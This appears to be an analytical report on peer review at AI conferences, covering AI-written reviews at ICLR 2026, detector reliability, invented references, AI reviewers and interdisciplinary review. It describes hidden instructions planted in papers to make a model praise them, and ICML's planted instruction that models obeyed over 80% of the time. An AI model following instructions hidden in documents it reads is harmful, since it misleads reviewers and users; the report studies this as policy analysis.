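Conferences that require authors to review assume that the named reviewers will do the work themselves. That assumption came into doubt at ICLR 2026. The conference received 19,525 valid submissions, and 18,054 reviewers sent in 76,139 reviews, a little over four each. Authors withdrew 5,042 papers, and another 13,763 reached a decision. ICLR accepted 5,355 papers, or 27.4% of all valid submissions.

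### What the rules allowed

ICLR let authors and reviewers use large language models as long as they disclosed it. It held them responsible for whatever they submitted, including falsehoods a model had produced. An author could have a model draft text, write code or suggest ideas, but every paper needed a human author who was responsible for it.

Reviewers could use a model to improve the grammar and clarity of a review. Having one write the whole review risked breaching ICLR's code of ethics, because the reviewer was responsible for any false statements in it and giving an unpublished paper to an outside service could break confidentiality. ICLR treated hidden instructions in a paper, such as white text on a white background telling a model to praise it, as attempted collusion. If the instructions led to a positive AI-written review, ICLR held both the authors and the reviewer accountable.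 Offenders could lose their own submissions.

### How many reviews did AI write?

Authors saw their reviews on 11 November 2025. Graham Neubig, a Carnegie Mellon University researcher who had submitted to the conference, suspected that AI had written some of his, and he offered a bounty for an analysis of all the reviews. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI-written text, did the analysis. Its model sorts text into five classes, from fully human-written, through three degrees of AI editing, to fully AI-generated. A week after the reviews came out, *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) reported that the model had classed 15,899 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated, and that more than half showed some AI involvement.

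Miryam Naddaf covered the finding in *Nature*. According to *AI Conference Overrun with AI Peer Review*, Plagiarism Today's summary of that article, reviewers each had five papers to review in two weeks, and a senior programme chair acknowledged that the load was heavy. ICLR's own figures suggest a slightly lighter load, with an average of 4.2 reviews over three weeks.

Pangram had a commercial reason to find a large number, and Emi ends by urging conferences to adopt AI detection. But the company sensibly tested the same model on ICLR's 2022 reviews, which predate ChatGPT, and the model classified none of them as fully AI-generated. This shows that the model rarely mistakes purely human writing for AI writing, but not how it classifies reviews that a person drafted and an AI then polished, a practice ICLR allowed.

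In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) had several language models rewrite 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, or write new reviews of the same papers, and then ran five AI-text detectors on the results. Pangram was among the best detectors.

| How the review came about | Share that Pangram labelled "AI" |
|---|---|
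| A person wrote it alone | 0% |
| A person wrote it and a model polished it under strict instructions | 3.1% |
| A person wrote it and a model, while polishing it, added content | about 20% |
| A person supplied the main points and a model expanded them | 92.6% |
| A model wrote it from the paper and the reviewing guidelines | 97.0% |

Even if every ICLR reviewer had used AI to carefully polish a draft, Pangram would have labelled only about 3% of the reviews as AI, not 21%. Looser use could explain much more of the figure. Someone who reads a paper, notes four problems and asks a model to write them up has done the reviewer's job, but Pangram will almost always give that review the same label as one from a reviewer who never opened the paper. Saha and colleagues conclude that the 21% probably overstates the number of fully AI-generated reviews. The figure may also miss some AI reviews,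 because some reviewers may have disguised AI text. After a commercial rewriting tool had processed a set of fully AI-generated reviews, Pangram labelled only 45% of them "AI", down from 100%. The 21% is best read as a rough estimate of the share of reviews mostly worded by a model, and it doesn't show how many of those reviewers also let the model judge the paper.

Emi argues that many reviewers used AI for more than phrasing their own opinions, because the more AI text a review contained, the higher the score it gave. Fully AI-generated reviews averaged about 4.4 and human ones about 4.1, but he would expect the averages to match if reviewers had used AI only for phrasing. Even then, they might differ if less critical reviewers were more likely to use AI. Either way, the effect on a typical paper is small, since one AI-generated review among four raises the average by less than a tenth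 of a point. That matters mainly for papers near the acceptance threshold, though ICLR has a great many of those.

AI use in reviewing was already growing. Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated that models had written or substantially modified 6.5% to 16.9% of the review text at four conferences held after ChatGPT's release. Their figure is a share of text and Pangram's is a share of reviews, so comparing them doesn't give a growth rate.

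ICLR responded the next day that it would use detectors only to decide which papers and reviews to examine, and would penalise people only where an area chair found concrete evidence, such as false claims or invented references. It then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. Area chairs could weigh this flag as they would a suspiciously short review, and reviewers they repeatedly reported for poor work would lose their place in the reviewer pool.

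### The leak and the reset of scores

On the morning of 27 November, during the discussion between authors and reviewers, ICLR learned of a bug in OpenReview, the website that hosts its reviewing. The bug let anyone who knew how to use it see the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs. OpenReview fixed it within about an hour, but someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 ICLR papers (45% of the conference, according to ICLR) and was circulating them. The next day ICLR found that a user had posted comments on 600 papers naming their reviewers.

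Anonymity lets a reviewer reject a paper without fear of its authors. After a bug removed that anonymity, ICLR received reports of attempted collusion between authors and reviewers, and found that outsiders had harassed, threatened and tried to bribe several reviewers. It also heard that people might have known about the bug since 11 November, so it could not assume that any part of the discussion was unaffected.

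ICLR froze the discussion, restored every review and score to its state before the discussion began, and gave each paper a new area chair whose name had not leaked. Starting again with new reviewers would have taken too much work. The new area chairs read the original reviews and the discussion up to the freeze, and judged how it would probably have ended. ICLR gave them until 6 January and grouped them in threes so they could consult each other on hard cases.

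The reset discarded every score change reviewers had made after reading the authors' replies. Arbuzov and colleagues' replay of such changes suggests that much of the movement in scores may not improve selection, so ICLR may have lost less than it seems. But it also lost corrections from reviewers who had misread a paper, except where the new area chair spotted them in the discussion.

ICLR later reported that acceptances had followed reviewers' opinions about as closely as in earlier years, and took this as a sign that the approach had worked. This is weak evidence, because area chairs who followed the restored scores would have produced the same pattern whether or not the scores were sound.

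### References to papers that do not exist

A language model asked for a citation may invent one that looks real. ICLR found many submissions with such references, or with real titles and badly wrong details. Unlike AI-written prose, an invented reference leaves evidence that anyone can check.

ICLR used software to extract each paper's references and look them up in bibliographic databases and on the web. The software raised many false alarms, for example by flagging real papers in other languages whose titles the authors had translated into English. Area chairs therefore looked at the flagged references, and the programme chairs then checked them all again by hand, so at least three people examined each paper before ICLR rejected it. Authors could appeal. ICLR desk-rejected 779 submissions, about 4%, and says that invented references partly explain why the rate was higher than in earlier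 years.

A smaller audit of computing education papers, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), shows how much hand-checking matters. It confirmed 30 of 464 suspicious references as invented, in 14 papers. In the proceedings of the field's main American conference, the number of invented references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

Other conferences accepted papers with invented references that were found only later. GPTZero, another company that sells AI detection, scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, and its staff checked each reference that its software flagged. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) reports the results. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyses the same data, counts 100 invented references in 53 papers, about 1% of those scanned. Each paper had passed three to five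 reviewers. Some references were obviously fake, with authors named John Smith and Jane Doe. Others were based on real papers, with a changed title or added authors.

GPTZero also had a commercial interest. Its chief executive told Goldman (2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*) that ICLR had hired the company to check future submissions. But readers can check the evidence without trusting the company's software, because it published the references.

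The problem grew quickly in computational linguistics. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, examined every paper from three of the field's conferences in 2024 and 2025 and found nearly 300 with at least one invented reference. Half of them came from EMNLP 2025. The Association for Computational Linguistics then checked the final versions of papers accepted for its 2026 conference and rejected more than 100 over references that did not exist. Reviewers had already caught many other papers with invented references at an earlier stage.

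These audits show that reviewers do not routinely check references, even where a conference asks them to, as NeurIPS did when it told its 2025 reviewers to flag invented references. None of the audits shows what share of papers with invented references reviewers catch, because that would also require a count of the ones they rejected.

Organisers disagree about what should happen to papers with invented references. ACL regards an invented reference as a breach of ethics, whether a person or a model produced it. The NeurIPS board told Goldman that a wrong reference does not necessarily invalidate a paper's content, since an author may only have asked a model to format a citation. Jessica (2026) asks whether conferences should retract the papers or let authors correct them in *Machine learning research is not serious research*, a sardonic post on a statistics blog.

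The board is right that a paper with a false reference may still have sound results. But the false reference shows that no author checked that entry, which is a reason to look harder at claims that are harder to verify. A clean reference list is much weaker evidence that a paper was checked carefully, because ordinary mistakes in formulas and tables appear to be far more common than invented references. Bianchi and colleagues' checker flagged a potentially significant error in 30.8% of accepted NeurIPS papers, while invented references turned up in about 1%.

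Reviewers do seem to mark down papers that rely heavily on AI for their text. Emi found that 9% of ICLR 2026 submissions were more than half AI text, and that average scores fell as the share of AI text rose. A similar pattern appeared at the management journal *Organization Science*. *AI in Peer Review*, by Dase, Colin-Arce and colleagues, summarizes the journal's analysis, which found that 3.2% of submissions with more than 70% AI text received an invitation to revise. The editors did not have the detector's results when they decided.

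### AI as an assistant to reviewers

Some conferences have openly tried using AI in reviewing. In 2025 ICLR ran a randomised trial, published by Nitya Thakkar and colleagues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026, in which an AI tool commented on reviewers' reports. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *APRES*, summarise the result as more specific and actionable reviews. Such reviews help authors revise, but they can still miss an error that invalidates the paper's conclusions.

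AAAI, a large general AI conference, went further for its 2026 meeting and gave every main-track submission one AI review, labelled as such. People still made the decisions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the first large-scale use of AI reviews at a real venue.

Fichtl and colleagues had three models review the same 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, using the versions that ICLR's reviewers had seen. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5 and two with downloadable weights, Meta's Llama 4 Scout and Alibaba's Qwen3-VL. The models could not search the web, where they might have found the real reviews.

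| Reviewer | Mean score, accepted papers | Mean score, rejected papers | Correlation with the average human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reviewers | 5.18 | 3.65 | |
| GPT-5 | 7.29 | 6.41 | 0.62 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 8.00 | 8.03 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3-VL | 7.95 | 7.86 | 0.13 |

All three models scored the papers far higher than human reviewers did. GPT-5 still ranked them in a similar order to the human reviewers, while the other two gave nearly every paper an 8.

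The written comments were more useful than the scores. GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per paper, compared with 11 for a human reviewer. Its reviews of ICLR papers covered 52% of the weaknesses listed by all the human reviewers combined, while a single human reviewer covered 27% of those listed by the others. When Fichtl and colleagues compared equal numbers of concerns, GPT-5 did about as well as a person. So its advantage comes from listing more concerns, and someone has to work out which of them are real.

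Human comments are also an imperfect standard, since the reviewers may all have missed the same flaw. A NeurIPS tutorial makes the same objection to judging AI reviewers by how well they predict past human scores. Planted errors give a better test. AI checkers have found up to 71% of them, while reviewers in the *BMJ* trials found about 30%. The papers and errors differed, so the comparison only suggests that AI checkers find more. It is consistent with having software look for mistakes with a clear right answer, while reviewers confirm them and judge the rest.

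### Why agreement between AI reviewers proves little

As reviewers, Llama and Qwen would agree on almost every paper because both rate almost every paper favorably, so their agreement would not help identify which papers to accept.

Arbuzov and colleagues' model of ICLR ratings helps to explain the general problem. Adding reviewers helps because their separate errors partly cancel. Copies of one model, or models with similar training, may make the same errors, and those don't cancel. Write an AI reviewer's reading of a paper as

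*x* = *s* + *b* + *e*,

where *s* and *e* are, as before, the paper's quality (with a variance of 1) and the error of one reading, and *b* is an error that all the AI reviewers share. Suppose, for illustration, that *b* has a variance of 2 and *e* of 0.2. Two readings share both *s* and *b*, so the correlation between them is

(1 + 2) ÷ (1 + 2 + 0.2) = 0.94.

The correlation of one reading with quality is 1 ÷ √3.2, or 0.56. Averaging removes the random error *e* but leaves the shared bias *b*, so even the average of a thousand such reviewers would not correlate with quality above 1 ÷ √3, or 0.58. Two human reviewers as noisy as those in the first round of ICLR 2026 have a correlation of 0.20 with each other, but the average of three has a correlation with quality of about 0.65 if their errors are independent. The human panel would choose better papers even though it would look much less reliable.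 Its advantage shrinks if human reviewers share errors too, for instance if they all favour polished writing.

Zhao and colleagues repeated the design of the NeurIPS consistency experiments with AI reviewers. They describe these reviewers as reliable and suggest that such systems could reduce the randomness of peer review. But they built their scoring criteria to predict how often other papers would cite a paper within a year. Citations measure a paper's influence rather than whether its claims are true, which limits what can be concluded from the work.

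Authors can also tailor papers more easily to a predictable reviewer. The same system, instructed to leave the results unchanged, rewrites papers to raise their predicted impact, and human experts preferred the new version 79% of the time. The rewriting may well have made the papers clearer, but it also raised their appeal without adding evidence. An author who knows which model a conference uses could do the same before submitting.

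### What venues allow, and whether the rules work

In May 2026 Fichtl and colleagues collected the rules for reviewers at 63 leading AI and language processing conferences and 48 leading medical journals.

| Rule on AI use by reviewers | AI conferences | Medical journals |
|---|---|---|
| Banned | 13 (21%) | 28 (58%) |
| Allowed in part | 32 (51%) | 18 (38%) |
| No rule | 17 (27%) | 1 (2%) |
| Venue runs its own AI reviews | 1 (2%) | 1 (2%) |

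Conferences with partial rules mostly allow help with language. The medical journals with partial rules focus more on confidentiality, and 15 of the 18 forbid reviewers from uploading the manuscript.

Rules that allow AI only for polishing are hard to enforce, because organisers have to tell polished reviews from generated ones. NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. If every reviewer had used AI only for polishing, a detector that wrongly flags 3% of such reviews would have flagged about 2,250. A complete ban removes the need for that distinction, but many polished reviews could go undetected. In Saha and colleagues' test, the detector Pangram labelled 75% of polished reviews as human.

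For its 2026 conference, ICML avoided detectors of that kind. Its *LLM Policy* set up two groups of reviewers, one that could not use language models at all and another that could use them to understand papers and polish reviews. ICML did not put anyone who strongly preferred the second group in the first. It then hid an instruction in every submitted PDF, visible to a model but not to a human reader, to include two particular phrases in the review. ICML picked the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of choosing any given pair for a paper was less than one in ten billion.

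Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026), in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*, report that 795 reviews by 506 reviewers in the no-AI group showed signs of AI use. Staff checked each review by hand, and the chance of any false accusation was 1 in 10,000. ICML deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers belonging to 398 of the reviewers, who owed reviews in return for their own submissions.

The 795 reviews were about 1% of all reviews at ICML, but only reviewers in the no-AI group could break that rule, so the rate among them must have been higher. The method also catches only people who give the PDF to a model and paste in the answer. Most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time in ICML's tests, and the trick was publicly known for nearly the whole review period. The count is therefore a minimum. It shows that some reviewers broke a rule they had agreed to, but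 not how many others the rule deterred. The reviewers who were free to use AI are not a useful comparison group because reviewers had partly chosen which group they were in.

The NeurIPS track for position papers, which argue for a view and are well suited to writing on AI risk, did rely on a detector. For 2026 it required people to write the papers themselves and use AI only for copy-editing. NeurIPS split each submission into passages and used Pangram to count how many were flagged. Pangram flagged every passage in 28.2% of papers when the passages were 250 to 350 words long, but in only 2.2% when they were about 100 words long. The organisers used the shorter passages, rejected 178 papers (18.4%) without a normal right of appeal, and asked for documentation of how another 123 had been written. For 77 of the 178 rejections, a score of at least 90% was enough on its own.

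The organisers had tested Pangram on permitted uses of AI, such as proofreading, and it flagged none, but they used only ten writing samples. Saha and colleagues caution that the false-alarm rate they measured on short reviews can't be used to infer a higher or lower rate for whole papers. If the detector's errors depend on an author's style, they could recur throughout a paper.

The rule did not stop AI writing from spreading. With the longer passages, Pangram flagged at least half of the text in 28.5% of position papers in 2025 and in 70.5% in 2026, the year of the ban. In the NeurIPS track for evaluations and datasets, the share rose from 5.6% to 43.7%. The increase in position papers might have been larger without the rule, but no one has data that could show it. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) surveyed 230 publications and institutional records in *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race*.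 They found little direct evidence of how authors and reviewers adapt once a rule is in place, and they warn against taking a venue's adoption of a rule as evidence that it deters anyone.

ICLR requires every paper for its 2027 meeting to include a statement of AI use. These statements depend on authors' honesty. The position papers that NeurIPS rejected included 22 whose authors had denied or not declared using AI, although Pangram flagged at least half of the text.

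## Reviewing work that crosses disciplines: FAccT, AIES and the machine learning conferences

Hardly anyone could judge every part of some AI risk papers unaided. To review a paper on who should be held responsible for a chatbot's mistakes, for example, a reviewer needs to understand both model evaluation and liability, and few people do. Rules on AI use in reviewing are nonetheless based on the assumption that a human reviewer could judge the whole paper without help.

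### The step between two fields

In a hypothetical paper, researchers ask a chatbot 500 questions about medicine doses, judge 8% of the answers dangerously wrong, and conclude that the company has a legal duty to stop the chatbot from answering such questions. A machine learning reviewer can check how the researchers chose the questions and graded the answers. A legal reviewer can check their account of negligence law, under which liability broadly depends on whether a harm was foreseeable and whether the company took reasonable care to prevent it. Each reviewer may find no fault in the part they can check.

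But the conclusion also depends on an 8% error rate on the authors' questions making injury to real users foreseeable, a claim that appears in neither half. That holds only if people ask the chatbot similar questions and act on the answers without checking them. The machine learning reviewer will probably regard this as a legal matter, and the lawyer will probably assume the experiment settled it.

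A mixed panel also gives each half of the paper less scrutiny. At the detection rate from the *BMJ* trials, three independent reviewers would together catch about 64% of major flaws. If only two of the three can judge the experiment and only one can judge the law, the panel would catch about 50% of major flaws in the experiment and 29% of those in the law. Three machine learning reviewers would do even worse on the law, and neither panel is likely to catch the missing step unless its members discuss it.

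### How FAccT chooses and uses reviewers

Two conferences exist largely for interdisciplinary work. The larger, the Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), is run by the computing society ACM and takes papers from computer science, law, philosophy and the social sciences. Authors assign their paper to one or more of six focus areas, such as "law and policy" or "evaluations and evaluation practices", and reviewers then bid on papers to review.

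The focus areas turned out to be a poor guide. FAccT (2025) reported that more than half of that year's submissions carried the evaluations label, which made it "somewhat uninformative". For its 2026 meeting, the conference also considered each reviewer's publications, which should help it find people who know one of a paper's subjects. But FAccT describes no rule that a paper on both law and evaluation must have a reviewer from each field. FAccT (2026) asks reviewers in its guide to say if they feel unequipped for a paper, so that the chairs can reassign it, but a lawyer who can judge half of the dosing paper may not feel unequipped.

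FAccT (2026) describes its latest completed review round, in which each paper had three reviewers and an area chair. Authors submitted by 13 January, saw preliminary reviews on 20 February and had three days to reply. The area chairs then accepted 109 papers, rejected 520 and invited revised versions of 304, due within three and a half weeks. The same reviewers read the new versions in slightly over a week, and 216 were accepted. Two thirds of the accepted papers had therefore gone through a second reading, which ICLR and NeurIPS do not offer in this form.

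| | FAccT 2026 | AIES 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers sent to reviewers | 933 | 748 |
| Papers accepted | 325 | 238 |
| Share of reviewed papers accepted | 34.8% | 31.8% |
| Reviewers | 640 | 648 |
| Senior reviewers | 126 | 42 |

FAccT reports an acceptance rate of 33%, counting 52 desk-rejected papers among the submissions. The rate was 26.8% in 2025. The chairs credit the increase to good submissions and the chance to revise, though a more lenient standard would also raise the rate.

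Work that crosses fields benefits from a chance to revise. In three weeks, the dosing researchers could find out how people actually use the chatbot or weaken their conclusion, but they would do so only if a reviewer had asked. FAccT admits that its tight schedule left some reviews without enough detail for area chairs or authors. It also says that a small group of reviewers and area chairs stopped responding, so the chairs had to replace them.

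How FAccT handles disagreement matters more for the unchecked step. In 2025 reviewers reached no clear consensus on 150 papers, about a fifth of those reviewed. At least one programme chair read the reviews, rebuttal and discussion for each, and that year's chairs came from computer science, philosophy and law. Where the review team agreed, the chairs followed its recommendation. This is a sensible use of the chairs' time, but it directs their attention to papers that divide reviewers, and reviewers may all approve a paper with a gap between two fields, as they would have approved the dosing paper.

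Under FAccT's August guide for authors (FAccT, 2026), programme chairs for the 2027 conference will now read the area chair's summary and recommendation for every paper, both before the first decisions and before the final ones. Reviewers will also discuss each paper before the authors reply, which is meant to combine their expertise. This discussion is probably the best opportunity to notice the missing step, since the lawyer can ask the engineer what the 8% measures. But it depends on reviewers taking part, and in 2025 the chairs had trouble getting them to. Reviewers also don't have to read appendices, where an author might describe the test questions.

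FAccT lengthened its review period from 13 weeks in the previous round to 20 weeks for 2027, with submissions due on 3 November 2026 and final decisions on 23 March 2027. Authors who receive a request to revise on 22 December have until 28 January. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, also announce a layer of senior area chairs and drop the ban on AI-written text in favour of disclosure. Some reviewers had spent their time enforcing the ban instead of assessing the substance of the papers.

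When a reviewer flags an ethical concern, FAccT's programme chairs can already bring in extra reviewers who know that area. The conference could do the same when an area chair sees that a conclusion in one field rests on a result from another.

Some AI risk research falls outside FAccT's scope. The conference does not accept work "focused on purely hypothetical concerns", or work without deep engagement with the social side of computing. A paper on how a future system might escape human control would be eligible only if the chairs decided that neither exclusion applied.

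### How AIES does it

The Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), which ACM runs jointly with the AI association AAAI, draws its programme co-chairs from computer science, law and policy, the social sciences, and ethics and philosophy. It recruits reviewers by open nomination, including self-nomination, and has advertised for them on the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers. For the 2026 meeting, AIES (2026) set a deadline of 21 May and promised decisions by 16 July, eight weeks later. Its call for papers does not mention a round of revision or a number of reviews per paper.

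According to AIES (2025), the conference's programme committee grew from 44 members in 2018 to 219 in 2024 and 690 in 2025, so at least 471 of the 2025 members had not served the year before. The larger committee can cover more fields, but its members have had less time to settle on a common standard. If AIES gives each paper three reviews, each ordinary member wrote about 3.5 in 2025, fewer than FAccT's average of 4.4. The organisers called 2025 their most competitive selection to date, but their figures show a lower acceptance rate in 2023, when they accepted 68 of 237 papers (28.7%).

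FAccT and AIES let authors publish only an abstract in the proceedings, because law reviews and many social science journals may refuse work that has already appeared in full. Few authors use the option, and at FAccT 2025, 11 of 218 accepted papers were published this way. The version of such a paper that readers eventually cite may differ from the one the conference reviewed.

### The same score in different fields

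Reviewers from different fields may also mean different things by the same score. The best evidence comes from within machine learning. In *Reviewer Scores Are Not Comparable Across Research Areas in ML Peer Review*, Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026) sorted 50,289 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 into topics by the wording of their titles and abstracts. They then compared acceptance rates across topics for papers with nearly the same average score, using only topics with at least 50 such papers.

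| Average score | All papers accepted | Five most accepted topics | Five least accepted topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 | 15.4% | 29.0% | 3.6% |
| 5.0 | 29.6% | 52.6% | 6.6% |
| 5.5 | 48.0% | 69.6% | 23.8% |
| 6.0 | 73.5% | 87.0% | 49.1% |

Among papers with an average review score of 5.0, those in the most accepted topics were eight times as likely to get in as those in the least accepted ones. Xu and colleagues stress that this is the largest gap they observed and that comparing the extremes exaggerates it. The table also pools six years in which the meaning of a score changed. In the research areas that ICLR has tracked since 2024, the score at which a paper had an even chance of acceptance fell by 0.33 to 1.09 points in two years. A topic whose papers mostly date from 2026 would therefore look favoured at 5.0 even if area chairs had treated it like any other.

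The typical gap is much smaller. Among 47 topics in 2026 alone, again at an average score of about 5.0, the median difference in acceptance rate between two topics was 6.18 percentage points. The topic at the 90th percentile had a rate 15.29 points above the topic at the 10th.

Chance could account for much of the gap in acceptance rates between topics. Suppose every topic had 50 papers with the same score and ICLR accepted 30% of them regardless of topic. The observed rates would still have a standard deviation of √(0.3 × 0.7 ÷ 50), or about 6.5 percentage points. The median difference between two topics would then be about 6 points, and the distance from the 10th to the 90th percentile about 17. Rates for topics with more papers would vary less, so this does not prove that the gaps are due to chance, but their size alone is weak evidence of another cause.

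A joint test of all the topics gives stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues fitted a model that predicts acceptance from a paper's score and year, then added which of 146 topics each paper belonged to. This improved the fit by 180.4. Uninformative labels would improve it by 146 on average, and by at least 180.4 about 3% of the time. Topic therefore seems to affect decisions at a given score, but the average effect is probably modest. It adds to the noise in ICLR's ratings, which is much larger.

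The result does not show that ICLR treats any topic unfairly. Two papers with the same score may differ in quality, and area chairs may know that reviewers in one topic are generous and correct for it. Xu and colleagues tested some simple explanations, but 79% of the spread in acceptance rates remained after they put each research area's scores on a common scale, and topics with a higher bar did not have more confident reviewers. They accept that subtler differences in how communities score could still explain the gaps. They also tried to repeat the study at NeurIPS but gave up, because NeurIPS publishes reviews of rejected papers only if the authors agree. They found 268 rejected papers there, against 4,562 accepted ones.

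The most relevant label for research on the harms of AI would be "Societal/Fairness", one of three that ICLR used only in 2024. Papers under those three labels had the largest disadvantages in the study. Xu and colleagues warn that this may partly reflect unclear definitions, since authors chose the labels themselves, and a single year of data cannot show whether the disadvantage lasted.

They single out no safety or alignment topic. The closest topic they discuss is reducing hallucination, meaning false statements that a model presents as fact. In 2025, ICLR accepted 41.0% of 39 papers on this topic, compared with 32.2% of all papers. In 2026, it accepted 28.7% of 108, compared with 28.5% of all papers. Hallucination is one of ten fast-growing topics whose acceptance rates averaged 32.5% in 2026, while ten established topics that were shrinking or growing slowly averaged 24.6% with almost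 the same median score. Safety research has also grown quickly, so it may have had a similar advantage, but the advantage for hallucination papers almost disappeared within a year.

If different groups of machine learning reviewers mean different things by a score of 5, there is little reason to expect a lawyer and an engineer to mean the same thing by it. A similar problem arose at FAccT in 2026, when some authors could not understand why an area chair had rejected a paper with positive scores. The chairs explained that area chairs use their own expertise as well as the scores. This discretion helps with a paper that spans two fields only if the area chair knows both.

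Conferences can match reviewers to the type of contribution, as the computational linguistics conference ACL did in 2023. Xu and colleagues report that an earlier disadvantage for unusual types of paper then became a slight advantage. They recommend that each research area write down its own review criteria, as AAAI did for the separate alignment track at its 2026 conference. Separate criteria help papers that fall within one area, but an engineer and a lawyer reviewing the dosing paper could each complete their own checklist without examining the step that connects the two parts.

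### Evidence from grant proposals

Outside AI, the best-known evidence concerns research funding. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, studied all 18,476 proposals submitted over five years to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme, which funds basic research in every discipline. They measured each proposal's interdisciplinarity by how far apart its fields were and how evenly it drew on them. More interdisciplinary proposals were less likely to win funding, even after allowing for the number of collaborators, the main research field and the type of institution.

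That finding suggests that a paper on law and language models may have a harder time at a general machine learning conference, where it competes with papers entirely within the reviewers' expertise. It applies less well to FAccT and AIES, which invite such work and recruit reviewers for it. The lower success rate doesn't show that assessors misjudged the proposals, because research that spans distant fields may also be harder to do well. The study covered only proposals, so it can't show whether reviewers let more errors through in finished papers that cross fields.

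Mismatched expertise may not explain every disagreement between reviewers. Hesselberg and colleagues found that reviewers' expertise had mostly small effects on disagreement over Norwegian grant applications. Reviewers from a single field already disagree a great deal, and a mixed panel may not disagree much more. The mixed panel does lose coverage, which measures of agreement do not capture.

### Where safety research appears

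*Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) argues that AI safety research neglects harm to Black people, partly by counting safety papers. The count covers 69,290 main-track papers that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. Seven are machine learning and language processing conferences, including NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, and the other three are FAccT, AIES and EAAMO, a small conference on equity and access. A language model classified each paper by its main concern, using the title and abstract. The safety category covered work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, which leaves out most work on making narrower systems reliable.

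Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 to 1,282 in 2025, or from 0.5% to 6.4% of all accepted papers. Of the 2,182 in total, 97.1% appeared at the seven machine learning and language conferences and 63 at FAccT, AIES and EAAMO. The three ethics conferences published so few because they are very small. The other seven published 97.5% of all the papers in the count. Safety papers make up 3.7% of what the ethics conferences published and 3.1% of what the others did, so the split is weak evidence for Silva's view that safety and ethics research are published in different places.

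Machine learning reviewers have judged nearly every safety paper at these venues, and most of the papers suit their expertise. Interpretability, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training account for 72% of the safety papers, and 93.8% rely on automated metrics. Only 1.1% include a study of people, and 0.4% audit a system. These reviewers would rarely see a claim about what happens to users or institutions.

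Scheming and deception, methods for controlling untrusted models, tests for dangerous capabilities, and biological risk are among the most alarming topics, but together they account for only 28 papers, 1.3% of the total. Silva's count excludes journals, workshops, preprints and company reports, so the low number does not show that researchers neglect these topics. Still, readers assessing claims about them will seldom be able to use acceptance at one of the ten conferences as a signal.

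The labels are less certain than the totals make them look. Silva had a second model classify a sample of the papers, and the two models agreed 85% of the time on whether safety or ethics was a real concern of a paper or only a side note. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.46 because most papers were labeled as having a real concern. Where the models disagreed on this question, a human check supported the original label in 29 of 34 cases. A count of a few dozen papers could change noticeably with a different model.

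A different definition of AI safety would shift the picture even more. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, found by searching two large indexes of academic publications and following the references of 11 influential works. Because they defined safety broadly, the largest group of papers deals with noise and outliers in data, a long-standing engineering concern that Silva would mostly classify as reliability. They ended their search in November 2023, before most of the growth that Silva records. They also warn that safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and that they left out discussions on LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, which are central to part of the field. A review limited to peer-reviewed work therefore makes ordinary robustness problems look like a large part of AI safety.

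Legal and policy analysis is scarce at the ten conferences as well. Silva counted 183 ethics papers on governance and law and 28 safety papers on governance and policy, together 0.3% of the papers the conferences accepted in six years. Legal scholars usually publish elsewhere, in the United States often in student-edited journals.

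## Law reviews and refereed law and policy journals

Law students choose and edit most of the articles that American law professors publish. In *Fixing Law Reviews*, Friedman (2018) cites a directory of 563 student-edited law journals in the United States and reports a survey of 142 editors at law schools' main reviews. Scholars who write about AI regulation also publish in refereed journals such as *Regulation & Governance*, *Computer Law & Security Review* and the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*.

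### From submission to offer

An author submits a manuscript through a shared platform to dozens of law reviews at once, whereas most other fields allow submission to only one journal at a time. About 80% of the manuscripts on Scholastica, the largest of these platforms, arrive in the six weeks after 1 February or 1 August. New student boards take over early in the year, so the editors who choose the most articles have had about three semesters of law school.

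Leading reviews receive between 1,500 and 2,500 manuscripts a year. If five editors share 2,000 of them, each has 400 to read. Most editors in a 2007 survey that Friedman cites spent five to thirty minutes on an article before deciding. Nance and Steinberg (2008), in *The Law Review Article Selection Process*, found that on average 3.5 editors read an article before the journal made an offer and 2.75 had to agree. A quarter of the editors they surveyed could make an offer without consulting anyone.

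The offer comes with a deadline of a few days, or one hour at some journals. The author then tells higher-ranked journals about the offer and asks them to decide before it expires. If one of them also makes an offer, the author can repeat the process with the journals ranked above it. One editor in the 2007 survey had taken an article from the journal ranked one place below and lost it the same day to the journal ranked one place above.

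Editors put aside whatever they were reading to deal with these requests, and they rarely have time to consult a professor. In Friedman's survey, 7.5% always sought faculty advice before accepting an article, 32% sometimes did, and 61% did very occasionally or never. Rejected authors often learn nothing from the process. Some journals never reply, so authors surveyed by Scholastica asked for rejection letters.

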